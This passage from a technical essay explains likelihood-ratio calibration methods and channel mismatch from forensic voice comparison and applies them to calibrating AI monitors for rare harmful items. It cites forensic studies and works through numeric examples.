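Again, the first sum is over harmful items and the second is over benign ones. Cllr is the penalty from step 2, halved and with logarithms to base 2, so logistic regression fits the line with the lowest Cllr on the calibration data. A system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1, so a useful system must score below 1.

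In a small example, three harmful items have likelihood ratios of 100, 10 and 0.5, and three benign items have ratios of 0.01, 0.1 and 2. The penalties for the harmful items are log₂(1.01), log₂(1.1) and log₂(3), or 0.014, 0.138 and 1.585, which average 0.58. The benign items have the same three penalties, so Cllr is 0.58. Nearly all of it comes from the two misleading ratios, 0.5 and 2, although both are only mildly misleading.

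If the 0.5 were 0.001 instead, the monitor's output would strongly favour the wrong side for one harmful item. That item's penalty would rise from 1.585 to 9.97, and Cllr would rise to 1.98, much worse than for a monitor that always answers 1. The penalty is deliberately severe, because someone who multiplied prior odds by 0.001 would almost certainly let the attack pass. This severity also makes Cllr unstable when one class is small. With ten harmful items, a single ratio of 0.001 adds about 0.5 to Cllr.

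### Isotonic regression, and splitting Cllr in two

A straight line assumes that each additional point of score adds the same amount to ln LR. Isotonic regression, which forensic scientists usually call pool adjacent violators, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower ratio. It sorts the items by score and merges neighbours whose labels are in the wrong order.

In the first example above, the order from lowest to highest is benign, benign, harmful, benign, harmful, harmful. The third and fourth items are out of order, so the algorithm pools them. The pool holds a third of the harmful items and a third of the benign ones, which gives it a ratio of 1. The bottom two items get a ratio of 0 and the top two a ratio of infinity, because no item of the other class scored as low or as high. Six items can't justify infinite ratios. A standard adjustment, Laplace's rule of succession, makes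 them finite, but the method still overfits its calibration data. Morrison, in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, tested the method on simulated scores from 100 same-source and 4,950 different-source comparisons. Its Cllr was lower than logistic regression's on the data used for fitting (0.231 against 0.251) but higher on new data (0.220 against 0.213).

Pool adjacent violators' tendency to fit too closely is useful for splitting Cllr into two parts. Applying the method to the validation ratios themselves gives the lowest Cllr that any order-preserving recalibration could reach on those items. This minimum is the discrimination loss, which comes from items in the wrong order. The rest of Cllr is the calibration loss.

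| Ratio of the third harmful item | Cllr | Discrimination loss | Calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 1.98 | 0.54 | 1.44 |

The change from 0.5 to 0.001 worsens the ordering somewhat, because the attack now ranks below all three benign items. But most of the damage is calibration loss, which a better function from scores to likelihood ratios could have avoided.

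Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, found very little calibration loss in a well-resourced system. They fitted logistic regression to about 427,000 telephone comparisons and tested it on 10 million others, with speech lasting from five seconds to a whole side of a conversation. Cllr averaged 0.376, compared with a minimum of 0.370. In contrast, an uncalibrated system that Morrison and colleagues use as an illustration had a Cllr of 1.068, which is worse than always reporting a likelihood ratio of 1. Adding a logistic-regression stage reduced this to 0.698. The whole improvement was a reduction in calibration loss, because a line with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order.

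### Curves that are not straight

Kernel density estimation smooths the calibration scores of each class into a curve and divides one curve by the other. Morrison's *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2015) compared this method with logistic regression in a simulation where the true ratios were known. The median error was 0.088 for kernel density estimation and 0.124 for logistic regression. However, the user has to choose how much to smooth, and the ratio can fall as the score rises. In Morrison's simulation, it dropped steeply at the top of the range, where the same-source calibration scores ran out. A monitor with this fault could report low ratios for the items it scores as most suspicious.

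Morrison's newer method, bi-Gaussianized calibration, maps scores to ln LR along a curve that never decreases. It relies on a result that van Leeuwen and Brümmer derive for perfectly calibrated systems. If ln LR has a Gaussian distribution in one class, it must also have one in the other, with the same variance σ² and with means of +σ²/2 and −σ²/2. σ therefore determines both distributions and the system's Cllr. The method first calibrates the scores roughly, for instance by logistic regression, and computes Cllr. It then finds the σ that corresponds to that Cllr, and stretches or compresses the scores until their overall distribution matches that of a perfectly calibrated system with that σ.

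The method assumes that well-calibrated scores should be Gaussian, though raw scores need not be. Morrison acknowledges that another family of distributions could serve as the target. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer doubted that calibrated scores from real systems are generally Gaussian, although their own data came close. The choice of method can matter very little. On real voice scores that departed moderately from equal Gaussians, every method Morrison tried had a Cllr between 0.168 and 0.172. For a monitor with plenty of labelled items, logistic regression is probably the right method to start with, and comparing it with a curved method would help show whether a line is good enough.

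### Reading a Tippett plot

Cllr is an average, so it can't show where the misleading ratios lie. A Tippett plot shows all of them. Its horizontal axis is log₁₀ LR, with 0 (a ratio of 1) in the middle. One curve rises to the right and shows the share of harmful items with ratios at or below each value. The other rises to the left and shows the share of benign items with ratios at or above each value. At 0, each curve's height is the share of that class with misleading ratios, which is a third for both classes in the first six-item example. Curves that are far apart and rise gently usually indicate a good system, because most harmful items then have ratios well above 1 and most benign items well below it.

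Shift bias means that the ratios are all too large or all too small. If every ratio is ten times too large, both curves sit one unit too far to the right and cross at about 1 instead of about 0. Adjusting a moves them back. Scale bias means that the ratios are all overconfident (too far from 1), which stretches the curves outwards and makes them too shallow, or all underconfident (too close to 1), which squeezes the curves together and makes them too steep. Adjusting b corrects this. An illustration in the consensus statement by Morrison and colleagues shows both biases, with curves that lie too far right and rise too steeply before calibration. After calibration, they cross near 0 with gentler slopes.

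Shift is easy to see, but scale bias can be hard to spot because a shallow curve may mean either a very good system or an overconfident one. A more exact check uses Van Leeuwen and Brümmer's result that, if a system is perfectly calibrated, the likelihood ratios of its different-speaker comparisons (for a monitor, its benign items) average exactly 1. At most 1 in 100 benign items can then have a ratio of 100 or more, since otherwise those items alone would push the average above 1. So, apart from chance variation, the benign curve should be no higher than 1% at log₁₀ LR = 2 and 0.1% at 3. The same limits apply to harmful items with ratios at or below 1/100 and 1/1,000.

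Checking a ratio of 10,000 this way takes tens of thousands of benign items. A forensic laboratory would struggle to collect that many recordings under the conditions of one case, but a company that processes millions of prompts a day could easily collect enough, if it can be reasonably sure the items are benign.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Machine-learning researchers usually measure calibration on probabilities. To compute the expected calibration error, they sort items into bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual share of harmful items, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for benign). Both measures depend on the base rate of the test set, unlike Cllr,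 which gives the two classes equal weight.

An invented stream of 10,000 items has 10 harmful ones, and three monitors score it. The first gives every item a 0.1% probability of being harmful, which is the base rate. The second gives 99% to 20 items, of which 5 are harmful, and 0.05% to everything else. The third matches the second but gives those 20 items the correct figure of 25%. To find Cllr, we convert each stated probability to odds and divide those odds by the prior odds.

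| Monitor | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every item | 0 | 0.0010 | 1.00 |
| 99% for 20 items | 0.0015 | 0.0020 | 0.70 |
| 25% for the same 20 items | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.70 |

The expected calibration error is perfect for the first monitor, which is useless, and looks excellent for the second, whose flags are right 25% of the time instead of 99%. The flagged items barely affect this measure because they make up only 0.2% of the stream, yet they are the only ones anybody would act on. The Brier score penalizes the second monitor, but all three values are so close to zero that any of them could easily be mistaken for a good result. They are meaningful only when compared with 0.0010, the score for stating the base rate every time. The second monitor scores worse than that, even though its ranking of the items is valuable and a simple correction would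 fix its numbers.

Cllr shows that the second monitor is informative, but it barely changes when a large error affects few benign items. A probability of 99% in this stream corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 99,000, whereas the true ratio for the flagged items is 333. Correcting this almost 300-fold overstatement improves Cllr only from 0.701 to 0.696, because just 15 of the 9,990 benign items are affected. The limit on the benign curve does reveal the error. If the ratios were calibrated, at most 0.001% of benign items could have a ratio of 99,000, but 0.15% do. A good Cllr is therefore not enough for monitors of rare harms, and a developer should also check the top end of the Tippett plot, where the decisions are made.

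### When there are few calibration items

Most monitors have plenty of benign items to calibrate on, but they may have few real harmful ones. For example, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts led back to only four known incidents. With so few harmful items, the fitted line can be far too steep. If the harmful and benign calibration scores don't overlap, logistic regression has no best slope, because a steeper line always fits better.

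Morrison and Poh show how much the method can matter, using a real case about which of two sisters was speaking in a mobile-phone recording. The analysts had five recordings of each sister and reduced each recording to one number. Four methods gave these likelihood ratios in favour of the younger sister:

| Method | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Two Gaussians with equal variance | about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
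| Bayesian calibration | 2,439 |
| Empirical lower and upper bounds (ELUB) | 5 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 4.6 |

The first figure is far too extreme to be justified by ten recordings. The method treats the fitted means and variance as exact, then extrapolates far beyond the data. The other three methods use different forms of shrinkage, which means they pull the ratio towards 1.

Bayesian calibration averages over all the parameter values that the calibration data D leave plausible, separately in the numerator and the denominator:

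LR = ∫ f(x | H₁, θ) p(θ | D) dθ / ∫ f(x | H₂, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

θ stands for the unknown means and variances. When data are scarce, many values of θ are plausible, so both distributions spread out and their ratio moves towards 1. Brümmer and Swart tested this with calibration data from only three speakers, which yielded 9 same-speaker and 27 different-speaker scores, and averaged the results over 1,000 random choices of speakers. The conventional method was overconfident and led to more errors than the Bayesian one. The gap narrowed with ten speakers. The score distributions also differed slightly between the calibration and test data, and neither method could correct for that. The Bayesian method's shrinkage towards 1 allows for having too little calibration data, but not for the data being unrepresentative.

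Regularised logistic regression adds imaginary items to the real ones. At each calibration score, Morrison and Poh place one imaginary item of each class, with small weights that add up to a fixed total, equivalent to five real items in their tests. The imaginary items carry no information about which class has higher scores, so they flatten the line, but they matter less as real data accumulate. Morrison and Poh acknowledge that the choice of five was arbitrary. Flattening the line worsens performance when the extra caution turns out to be unnecessary. On one set of voice scores from 61 speakers, it raised Cllr from 0.261 to 0.290.

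ELUB leaves moderate ratios alone and caps extreme ones. To find the upper cap, suppose we act on every item whose ratio exceeds a threshold L, where L is above 1. Add one misleading item to each class as a precaution, then let M be the share of harmful items at or below L and F the share of benign items above it. If L is the right threshold for the prior odds and the losses from each kind of error, acting on every benign item would have L times the expected loss of missing every harmful one. The relative expected loss is therefore M + L·F with the system and 1 if we never act. The cap is the highest L at which M + L·F is no more than 1. If the classes don't overlap, with N₁ harmful and N₂ benign items, M is 1/(N₁ + 1) and F is 1/(N₂ + 1), so the cap is N₁(N₂ + 1)/(N₁ + 1). For the sisters this is 5 × 6/6, or 5.

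The same formula gives uneven caps for a monitor. With 10 harmful and 100,000 benign calibration items whose scores don't overlap, the upper cap is about 91,000, but the lower cap is only about 1/11. A score can therefore be strong evidence of harm, because there are many benign items, but only weak evidence that an item is harmless, because there are just ten attacks. Even the upper cap is trustworthy only if future attacks resemble those ten.

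The number of items can also overstate how much independent data there is. When Morrison and Poh compare every speaker in a set with every other, they base the amount of shrinkage on the number of speakers rather than the much larger number of scores, because scores that share a recording are not independent. By the same reasoning, a thousand attack prompts written by a dozen red-teamers should count as far fewer than a thousand independent prompts.

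### How the methods compare as samples grow

Wang and Hughes, in *System performance as a function of calibration methods*, compared logistic regression with the three shrinkage methods at different sample sizes. They started from recordings of 90 speakers of southern British English saying "um". In an earlier experiment with these recordings, Cllr had varied between 0.13 and 1.22 depending on which speakers were assigned to which set. They then simulated scores with the same averages, spread and skew as the real ones. They generated calibration and test sets of 20 to 100 speakers each, in steps of 10, and repeated every experiment 100 times. The range in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest Cllr across those repetitions.

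| Method | Mean Cllr | Range of Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.37 to 0.38 at every size | 0.27 with 20 speakers, 0.06 with 100 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.54 with 20 speakers, 0.41 with 100 | about 0.1 or less |
| Bayesian calibration | 0.54 to 0.56 at every size | about 0.1 or less |
| ELUB | 0.65 to 0.66 at every size | 0.59 with 20 speakers, about 0.27 with 100 |

Wang and Hughes recommend the Bayesian method or regularised logistic regression for small samples, because their results vary least, and ordinary logistic regression for more than 40 speakers. They put reducing uncertainty ahead of reaching the lowest possible Cllr. But stability alone is not worth much, since a system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 has a Cllr range of zero. With 20 speakers, ordinary logistic regression had a much lower average Cllr than either of the methods they prefer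 for small samples. Its worst Cllr can't have been above about 0.65, which is only moderately worse than the typical Cllr of those two methods.

The poor results for ELUB also call for some caution. Wang and Hughes write that it produced Cllr values above 1 even with 100 speakers, but a mean of 0.66 and a range of 0.27 would put the highest value at no more than 0.93. They also used software from Morrison and Poh, who normally apply the caps to ratios from the equal-variance Gaussian model. In the simulation, different-speaker scores were more than eight times as spread out as same-speaker scores, which badly violates the equal-variance assumption. The poor results may therefore be due to the model rather than the caps, and the same violation probably hurt the Bayesian method, which also pools the variance.

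Another option when data is scarce is to skip the calibration model. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, study a system that judges whether two texts have the same author. Its uncalibrated ratios can overstate the evidence when texts are long or repetitive, so Barlow and colleagues scale each ratio down using a formula based on the text itself. Across 15 collections, including emails, tweets and academic papers, the better of their two formulas beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests. Agent transcripts also vary widely in length and contain a lot of repetition, so a similar correction might help monitors that add up evidence over a transcript. But the formulas are specific to one system, and a developer would still need labelled items to check whether a correction worked.

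### Can the degree of calibration be measured?

Specialists disagree about whether calibration loss, or any similar number, is a meaningful measure of how well calibrated a system is in casework, where validation sets are small. They agree on the definition of perfect calibration, which van Leeuwen and Brümmer state as "the LR of the LR is the LR". For example, if a monitor gives some items a ratio of 100, a harmful item must be 100 times as likely as a benign one to receive that ratio. But van Leeuwen and Brümmer also point out that the definition provides no practical way to judge how close a system comes to perfect calibration. Judging this requires an estimate of how often each ratio occurs in each class, which is the original calibration problem.

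Estimating calibration loss by pool adjacent violators makes well-calibrated systems look miscalibrated. In Morrison's simulation with 100 same-source and 4,950 different-source scores, the true likelihood ratios had a Cllr of 0.251 on the data used for fitting. Pool adjacent violators reduced this to 0.231. Reading the difference as calibration loss would give a loss of 0.020 for ratios that were exactly right. That is more than three times the loss that van Leeuwen and Brümmer found in a real system tested on 10 million comparisons.

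The consensus statement recommends that practitioners report Cllr with a Tippett plot, and tell the court if they see signs of miscalibration in either. It does not call for a separate calibration metric, which avoids false precision but relies heavily on the practitioner's judgment. Morrison suggests that if two systems have the same Cllr, the better calibrated is the one whose output is closer to that of a perfect Gaussian system, but this requires accepting the Gaussian system as the ideal. Researchers are still looking for a good metric, and *Consistency Metrics for LR-Systems* (Klomp, 2024), a thesis written with the Netherlands Forensic Institute, compares several candidates.

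A monitor's developer can check calibration on benign data more reliably than a forensic practitioner can. When the developer has hundreds of thousands of benign items, chance has little effect on the benign curve, so ratios that break its limits are good evidence of overstatement. On the harmful side, a developer with a few dozen real attacks has too small a sample, as does a practitioner with a few dozen speakers. One partial remedy would be to simulate many validation sets of the same size from a perfectly calibrated system and record how much calibration loss appears by chance. If the monitor's own loss fell within that range, it would not be evidence of miscalibration, but with so few attacks the range might be wide enough to hide a serious error.

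## How does forensic speech science handle channel mismatch?

Calibration only works if the calibration data resemble the items the system will judge. In voice comparison they seldom do without deliberate effort, because case recordings rarely sound much like the clean speech in most research databases. Forensic scientists try to remove the channel's effects from the measurements, and they look for other recordings made under the same conditions as those in the case. If they can't find any, it is better to give no likelihood ratio.

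### How a channel moves a score

An automatic system compares recordings by their features, which are numbers that describe the sound's spectrum. It takes about a hundred short slices from each second of a recording and reduces each slice to a few dozen features. The spectrum depends on the speaker's vocal tract, but also on everything between the speaker's mouth and the stored file. A codec, which is software that compresses speech for transmission or storage, discards some of the detail. Background noise adds energy to the spectrum. A distant microphone picks up less of the voice and more of the room's reverberation, which smears each sound into the next.

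Real cases usually combine several of these effects. OSAC's *Issues in Data Processing and Relevant Population Selection* (2022), guidance from a US body that develops forensic standards, rates the effect of device and transmission channel differences on performance as usually moderate and occasionally severe. It also notes that most studies vary one condition at a time, so researchers know little about how mismatches interact.

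A mismatch is particularly harmful when it affects the two halves of the likelihood ratio unequally. In one long-established type of system, the practitioner fits a probability model K to the features of the known speaker's recording. A second model B, the background model, describes recordings of other people from the relevant population. If the questioned recording has T slices with features x₁ to x_T, the score is

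score = (1/T) Σ_t [ ln f(x_t | K) − ln f(x_t | B) ]

Any model of clean speech fits a questioned recording from a noisy telephone line badly. If K and B both come from similar recordings, the noise lowers both terms by similar amounts, so much of the difference between them remains. But if K comes from another noisy telephone line and B from a studio, the noise lowers the second term more than the first, so the score rises regardless of who is speaking. Other combinations of recordings could bias the score downward.

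### The phone under the mattress

In a 2017 case in New South Wales, Australia, the questioned recording was a mobile call to the emergency services, made from a phone wedged under a mattress on a carpeted floor, some distance from the speaker. The known recording was an MP3 of a landline call from a very reverberant room in a jail, where other people were talking loudly. *The impact in forensic voice comparison of lack of calibration* (Morrison, 2017) describes how a practitioner compared the two recordings and tests a replica of the practitioner's system. Morrison had written a critique of the practitioner's report for the case, so he was not a neutral observer.

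The practitioner extracted 72 seconds of speech from the jail call and 63 utterances, totalling 280 seconds, from the emergency call. Because the number of speakers in the emergency call was in dispute, the practitioner calculated a separate result for each utterance. The background model was built from recordings of 71 Australian men who wore headset microphones and gave each other directions around a map. The results ranged from 1.6 to 5.5, with a median of 2.4, and the practitioner reported them as likelihood ratios. The practitioner's report contained no test of the system under conditions like those of the case.

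Morrison raised two main objections. First, the mismatch was unequal, because the numerator came from a noisy, reverberant telephone call and the denominator from high-quality recordings. Second, the reported numbers were uncalibrated scores. The background model had 80,895 parameters, which made it hard to estimate well, and neighbouring slices of speech are not independent. The practitioner had also averaged the logarithms over the slices, as in the formula above. Adding them is the usual way to combine independent evidence. For an utterance of average length (4.44 seconds, or 444 slices), that would turn the median figure of 2.4 into about 10¹⁶⁹, and neither figure is a credible strength of evidence.

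The case ended in a plea deal before Morrison could run his tests. He ran them afterwards, but he had no recordings that matched the mattress or jail conditions, so he used a database modelled on a different case. Its questioned recordings were landline calls with office noise, and its known recordings had reverberation and ventilation noise. The known recordings were processed versions of high-quality originals, so Morrison could train one background model on the processed speech of 105 speakers and another on the clean originals. He tested both models on 61 speakers, with the questioned recordings cut into 4.44-second blocks. He tried each model with and without logistic-regression calibration on data from the test conditions. The minimum Cllr in the last column is the discrimination loss.

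| Background model trained on | Calibrated | Cllr | Minimum Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality speech | No | 0.957 | 0.844 |
| Speech in the known speaker's condition | No | 0.952 | 0.654 |
| High-quality speech | Yes | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| Speech in the known speaker's condition | Yes | 0.674 | 0.658 |

The first row shows the practitioner's method. Almost all its outputs were slightly above 1, whether or not the two recordings came from the same person, so it was barely more useful than a system that always outputs 1. Its outputs were on average 18% higher than those in the second row, where matching the background data had removed the bias. The second row's Cllr is hardly any better because its uncalibrated values are all close to 1. Matching did improve the minimum Cllr, but calibration is needed to make use of that improvement.

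Calibration alone did not correct for the mismatch. If studio background data had raised every score by the same amount, logistic regression would have removed the bias by changing the offset, and the last two rows would be the same. The third row is much worse, so the mismatch must have affected some comparisons more than others and changed their order.

Even the best system performed poorly, which is unsurprising with less than five seconds of questioned speech. Because the test conditions differed from those of the case, the results don't show how the practitioner's system would have performed on the actual recordings, but they are good reason to doubt that it would have performed well. Morrison argues that anyone who offers such evidence should be required to test the system under conditions close enough to those of the case.

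Unequal mismatch can arise even within a single recording. *Mismatched distances from speakers to telephone in a forensic-voice-comparison case* (Enzinger and Morrison, 2015) describes a call in which speaker B was talking on a mobile phone while speaker A stood a short distance away and later moved closer. The prosecution attributed a disputed passage to A, and the defence attributed it to B. Most of A's undisputed speech was far from the phone, whereas B's speech and the disputed passage were both near it. Without a correction, the passage could resemble B's speech just because both were spoken close to the phone. Enzinger and Morrison used recordings of other speakers to test three methods of compensating for this.

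### How much evidence a channel destroys

In *The individual and the system*, Hughes, Harrison and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of the channel while keeping the speech the same. They compared studio recordings of 97 young men in a mock police interview with four versions of a telephone conversation by the same men. Each version contained the same 60 seconds of vowels. Their system used formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract.

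| Version of the questioned speech | Equal error rate | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| Studio recording | 10.3% | 0.37 |
| Landline | 26.0% | 0.73 |
| Simulated mobile call, 12.2 kilobits per second | 31.7% | 0.81 |
| Simulated mobile call, 4.75 kilobits per second | 32.0% | 0.83 |

Hughes and colleagues calibrated each version's scores on comparisons of the same kind, so poorly matched calibration data can't explain the decline. The channel had removed or distorted much of the information that distinguishes speakers, and calibration can't restore it.

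The bit rate made little difference, although the lower one compresses speech far more heavily. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the mismatch, rather than poor quality in itself. Nash tested how duration, noise, reverberation, bandwidth and codecs affect an automatic system, and also found that comparing a clean recording with a noisy one gave worse results than comparing two equally noisy ones. Duration was an exception, since comparing a 10-second recording with a 30-second one gave better results on average than comparing two 10-second recordings. A practitioner therefore shouldn't shorten the longer case recording to match the other, although OSAC recommends shortening the *relevant-population* recordings to match those in the case.

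Average results also hide large differences between speakers. In a follow-up, *Effects of formant analysis settings and channel mismatch*, Hughes, Harrison and colleagues ran 50 combinations of formant settings on each channel and computed a separate Cllr for each speaker. About 5% of speakers had a Cllr above 1 in the studio condition, compared with up to 15% in the two mobile conditions. They argue that even a test under the conditions of the case doesn't give an analyst the most important information, the probability of an error for the two voices being compared. This is a fair criticism, but they had not found a reliable way to predict which voices would be problematic, so it is hard to see how a practitioner could act on it.

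### Correcting the features and the scores

The easiest remedy is to correct the features. Suppose a channel multiplies the voice's strength s at some frequency by a constant h. Features generally use logarithms, and ln(h·s) = ln h + ln s, so the channel adds the same constant, ln h, to every slice of the recording. Subtracting each feature's average over the whole recording removes that constant. The usual version also divides by the standard deviation.

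This works well against a steady filter, but noise adds to the voice instead of multiplying it, codecs change their behaviour from moment to moment, and reverberation carries over from one slice to the next. The New South Wales practitioner had applied this correction. Morrison doubted that it could cope with such extreme differences, and his replica was biased as he had predicted. Cleaning up the audio by ear is also risky. OSAC warns that processing can make speech easier for people to understand but harder for automatic systems to compare.

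A practitioner can also correct the scores by normalising them. The software compares each of the two recordings with recordings of a reference group of unrelated speakers under the same conditions, then uses the mean and standard deviation of the results to rescale the original score. Klug, Jessen and colleagues, in *Collection and analysis of multi-condition audio recordings for forensic automatic speaker recognition*, tested this on recordings from real cases at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. They compared voice messages with each other and with intercepted telephone calls.

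| Treatment of the scores | Cllr, two voice messages | Cllr, voice message and telephone call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 14.73 |
| Normalisation only | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Calibration only | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.54 |

Mismatch lowered the scores of same-speaker pairs but hardly changed those of different-speaker pairs, so the two groups overlapped more. Normalisation and calibration together made the likelihood ratios usable, but they were still much weaker than those from matched recordings.

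The mismatched results are rough because the test included only seven speakers. One speaker's recordings did not match each other well, and removing him improved the final Cllr from 0.54 to 0.41. Klug and colleagues suggest that screening out such speakers can improve a system's performance. But a suspect might be such a speaker, and a test that excluded people like him would then make the system look more reliable than it was.

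### Matching the data to each recording

Morrison's results support using background data that match the known recording, and calibration pairs that each contain one recording in the known condition and one in the questioned condition.

Calibration pairs have to match the recordings being compared, even when a system separates speakers well. In Klug and colleagues' comparison of two matched conditions, the system separated speakers about equally well on voice messages and telephone calls, with equal error rates of 2.2% and 2.3%. But raw scores were higher for voice messages, for both same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. Calibrating voice messages with telephone data would therefore make all the likelihood ratios too high, and a practitioner without labelled voice messages couldn't tell by how much. Normalisation removed most of the difference in scores but required a reference group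 of voice messages.

Whispering is a more extreme example. In *Automatic speaker recognition with variation across vocal conditions*, Hughes, Wormald and colleagues (2023) recorded six phoneticians speaking in 17 different ways and calibrated the system on ordinary reading by 20 other people. When both recordings were whispered, the discrimination loss was only 0.07, so the system could still tell the speakers apart almost perfectly. But the calibration loss was 0.91, which brought the total Cllr to 0.98 and made the likelihood ratios almost useless. Six speakers are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but Hughes and colleagues' recommendation to add whispered speech to the calibration data follows directly from the result.

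No database matches a case in every respect, so practitioners need to know which differences they can ignore. Van der Vloed, Kelly and Alexander (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Device Variability on Forensic Speaker Comparison*, present a Dutch database in which several devices recorded the same speech simultaneously. In a talk available on Superlectures, van der Vloed described using it to run mock cases for all 25 combinations of five devices in the case recordings and five in the relevant-population data. Substituting one of the three close microphones for another did little harm. A microphone across the room was intermediate. Intercepted telephone calls were a poor substitute for recordings from any of the microphones, and vice versa. A practitioner can therefore probably ignore the make of a close microphone, but not the difference between a microphone and a telephone.

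When real telephone data are scarce, researchers can simulate them by running clean speech through a telephone codec. Njegovec (2025), in *Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition*, tested this on the same Dutch database, passing the high-quality recordings through various codecs and comparing the results with real intercepts of the same conversations. Codec mismatches caused a significant loss of performance, and reproducing the conditions of a real telephone network proved difficult. A real call may pass through undocumented stages of processing that the designer of a simulation would not know to include. Njegovec did find that cross-processing data sets with mismatched codecs might reduce the calibration loss. OSAC allows simulated data in casework only if someone has first shown that they give results comparable to those from real recordings.

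If representative data don't exist and can't be collected, OSAC advises stopping the examination. Such a rule greatly limits how often examiners can use an automatic system. At the German police office, only 10–20% of voice comparison cases over 15 years met the requirements for automatic analysis, which included sufficient recording quality and consistent language and recording conditions. The proportion then fell, possibly because investigators submitted fewer telephone calls and more voice messages, videos and surveillance recordings, for which the office had no validation data.

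### Choosing calibration data for each trial

A system that processes thousands of comparisons needs to select its calibration data automatically. *Trial-Based Calibration for Speaker Recognition in Unseen Conditions* (McLaren, Lawson and colleagues, 2014) proposes doing this separately for every trial, meaning each pair of recordings to be compared. Software selects calibration recordings that resemble each recording in the pair and fits a new calibration model to them. The method is modelled on what forensic experts do by hand.

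The original method always produced an answer, even when nothing in the calibration set resembled the trial. Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues added the option of giving no answer in *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition*.

1. Measure how similar the conditions of the known recording are to those of every candidate for the known side of a calibration pair. Do the same for the questioned recording and the candidates for the questioned side.
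2. Keep every candidate whose similarity exceeds a threshold, which was 5.5 in their final configuration. If this yields more than 100 same-speaker pairs, raise the threshold until only about the best 100 remain.
3. Pair each selected known-side recording with each selected questioned-side recording. If fewer than 20 of these pairs come from the same speaker, reject the trial.
4. Otherwise, fit a logistic-regression line to the scores of the selected pairs, and use it to convert the trial's score to a likelihood ratio.

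Ferrer and colleagues give a toy example with six candidates for one side and eight for the other. At a threshold of 4.5, four of the six and five of the eight are similar enough, giving 20 possible pairs. Only four of those pairs have the same speaker on both sides, so a system that requires at least 20 same-speaker pairs would reject the trial.

The measure of similarity has to respond to recording conditions but not to voices. If it also responded to voices, and the two recordings in a trial came from people who sound very different, the software would choose speakers like the first person for one side and speakers like the second for the other. Hardly anyone would appear on both sides, so the system would have too few same-speaker pairs and would reject the trials that are easiest to decide. Ferrer and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to estimate how much more probable two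 recordings are if they share conditions than if they don't. The training data included many speakers in hundreds of conditions, which they defined by features such as microphone, language, type of degradation and vocal effort.

A line fitted to 20 same-speaker pairs can easily be wrong, so step 4 also uses regularisation. The system first fits one global line, with offset a₀ and slope b₀, to all the calibration data. When it fits a new line to the selected pairs, it adds a penalty for moving away from the global one:

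penalty = λ L₀ [ (b − b₀)²/b₀² + (a − a₀)²/a₀² ]

L₀ is the loss that the global line incurs on the selected pairs, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Ferrer and colleagues set λ to 0.05. Changing the slope by half then adds a penalty of 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25% of L₀, so the line changes that much only if doing so reduces the loss on the selected pairs by at least that amount. The shrinkage methods in the previous section pull ratios towards 1 when data are scarce, whereas this method pulls them towards the values given by the global line, which may be badly wrong for the trial.

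### How well it worked

Ferrer and colleagues report the percentage by which each Cllr exceeds the Cllr obtained with calibration data from the same condition. An excess of 0% means the result is as good as with ideal data, and 100% means Cllr is twice as high. They tuned the method on seven development conditions, including mobile calls, added noise, reverberation and speech passed through a codec.

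When the calibration set included matching data for every condition, a single global line had an average excess of 32%. Choosing calibration data for each trial reduced this to 2% or less, and the version that could reject trials refused 16% of them. Ferrer and colleagues then removed all the well-matched data for each condition. The global line's average excess rose to 85%, and per-trial calibration without rejection did no better. With rejection, the system refused 82% of trials, as intended.

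The results on recordings supplied by the FBI are more informative, because Ferrer and colleagues did not use them to choose their settings. The ten conditions covered different microphones, telephones and languages. With calibration data from other speakers in the same collection, per-trial calibration reduced the average excess from 92% to about 10%. Most of that improvement came from one condition, Arabic speech recorded with studio microphones, where the excess fell from 802% to below 50%. Across the other nine conditions, the average fell from about 13% to 6%.

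In a harder test, the calibration data came from entirely different collections, and 96% of the recordings were telephone speech. Excluding the Arabic condition again, the average excess fell from about 58% to 27% without rejection. With rejection, the system refused 29% of all trials but only 17% of those in the Arabic condition, and the Cllr for the Arabic trials it accepted was more than 20 times as high as with matched data. A similar failure had occurred in development. The system had no well-matched data for trials with clean interview recordings, but it accepted 87% of them and more than doubled their Cllr.

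Both failures involved very clean recordings, on which the system separated speakers particularly well. Ferrer and colleagues suspect that the similarity model was trained mostly on degraded speech and could not detect differences between clean recordings. If so, the safeguard against unfamiliar conditions was unreliable in conditions rare in its training data.

### Why reject a trial instead of reporting a ratio of 1?

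When matched data ran out, Ferrer and colleagues neither used the global line nor reported a likelihood ratio of 1, because either result might be very different from a well-calibrated ratio. A ratio of 1 is a finding that the recordings are equally probable whether or not the defendant is the speaker. If the correct ratio were 1/1,000, reporting 1 would conceal strong evidence in the defendant's favour. They cite Schwartz, a forensic practitioner, who distinguishes an "inconclusive" result from a decision that the comparison isn't feasible.

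The distinction between a ratio of 1 and no ratio makes no practical difference to someone who has to act immediately and has no other information, because both leave the prior odds unchanged. It matters when more can be done, such as collecting better data or asking someone to listen to the recordings. It also matters when measuring performance. Each ratio of 1 adds a penalty of 1 to the average for its class, so replacing rejections with 1s would make it impossible to tell a system that found weak evidence from one that could not weigh it. But a system that may reject trials can improve its Cllr by refusing the difficult ones, so Cllr should always appear alongside the rejection rate.

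### What per-item calibration would require of a monitor

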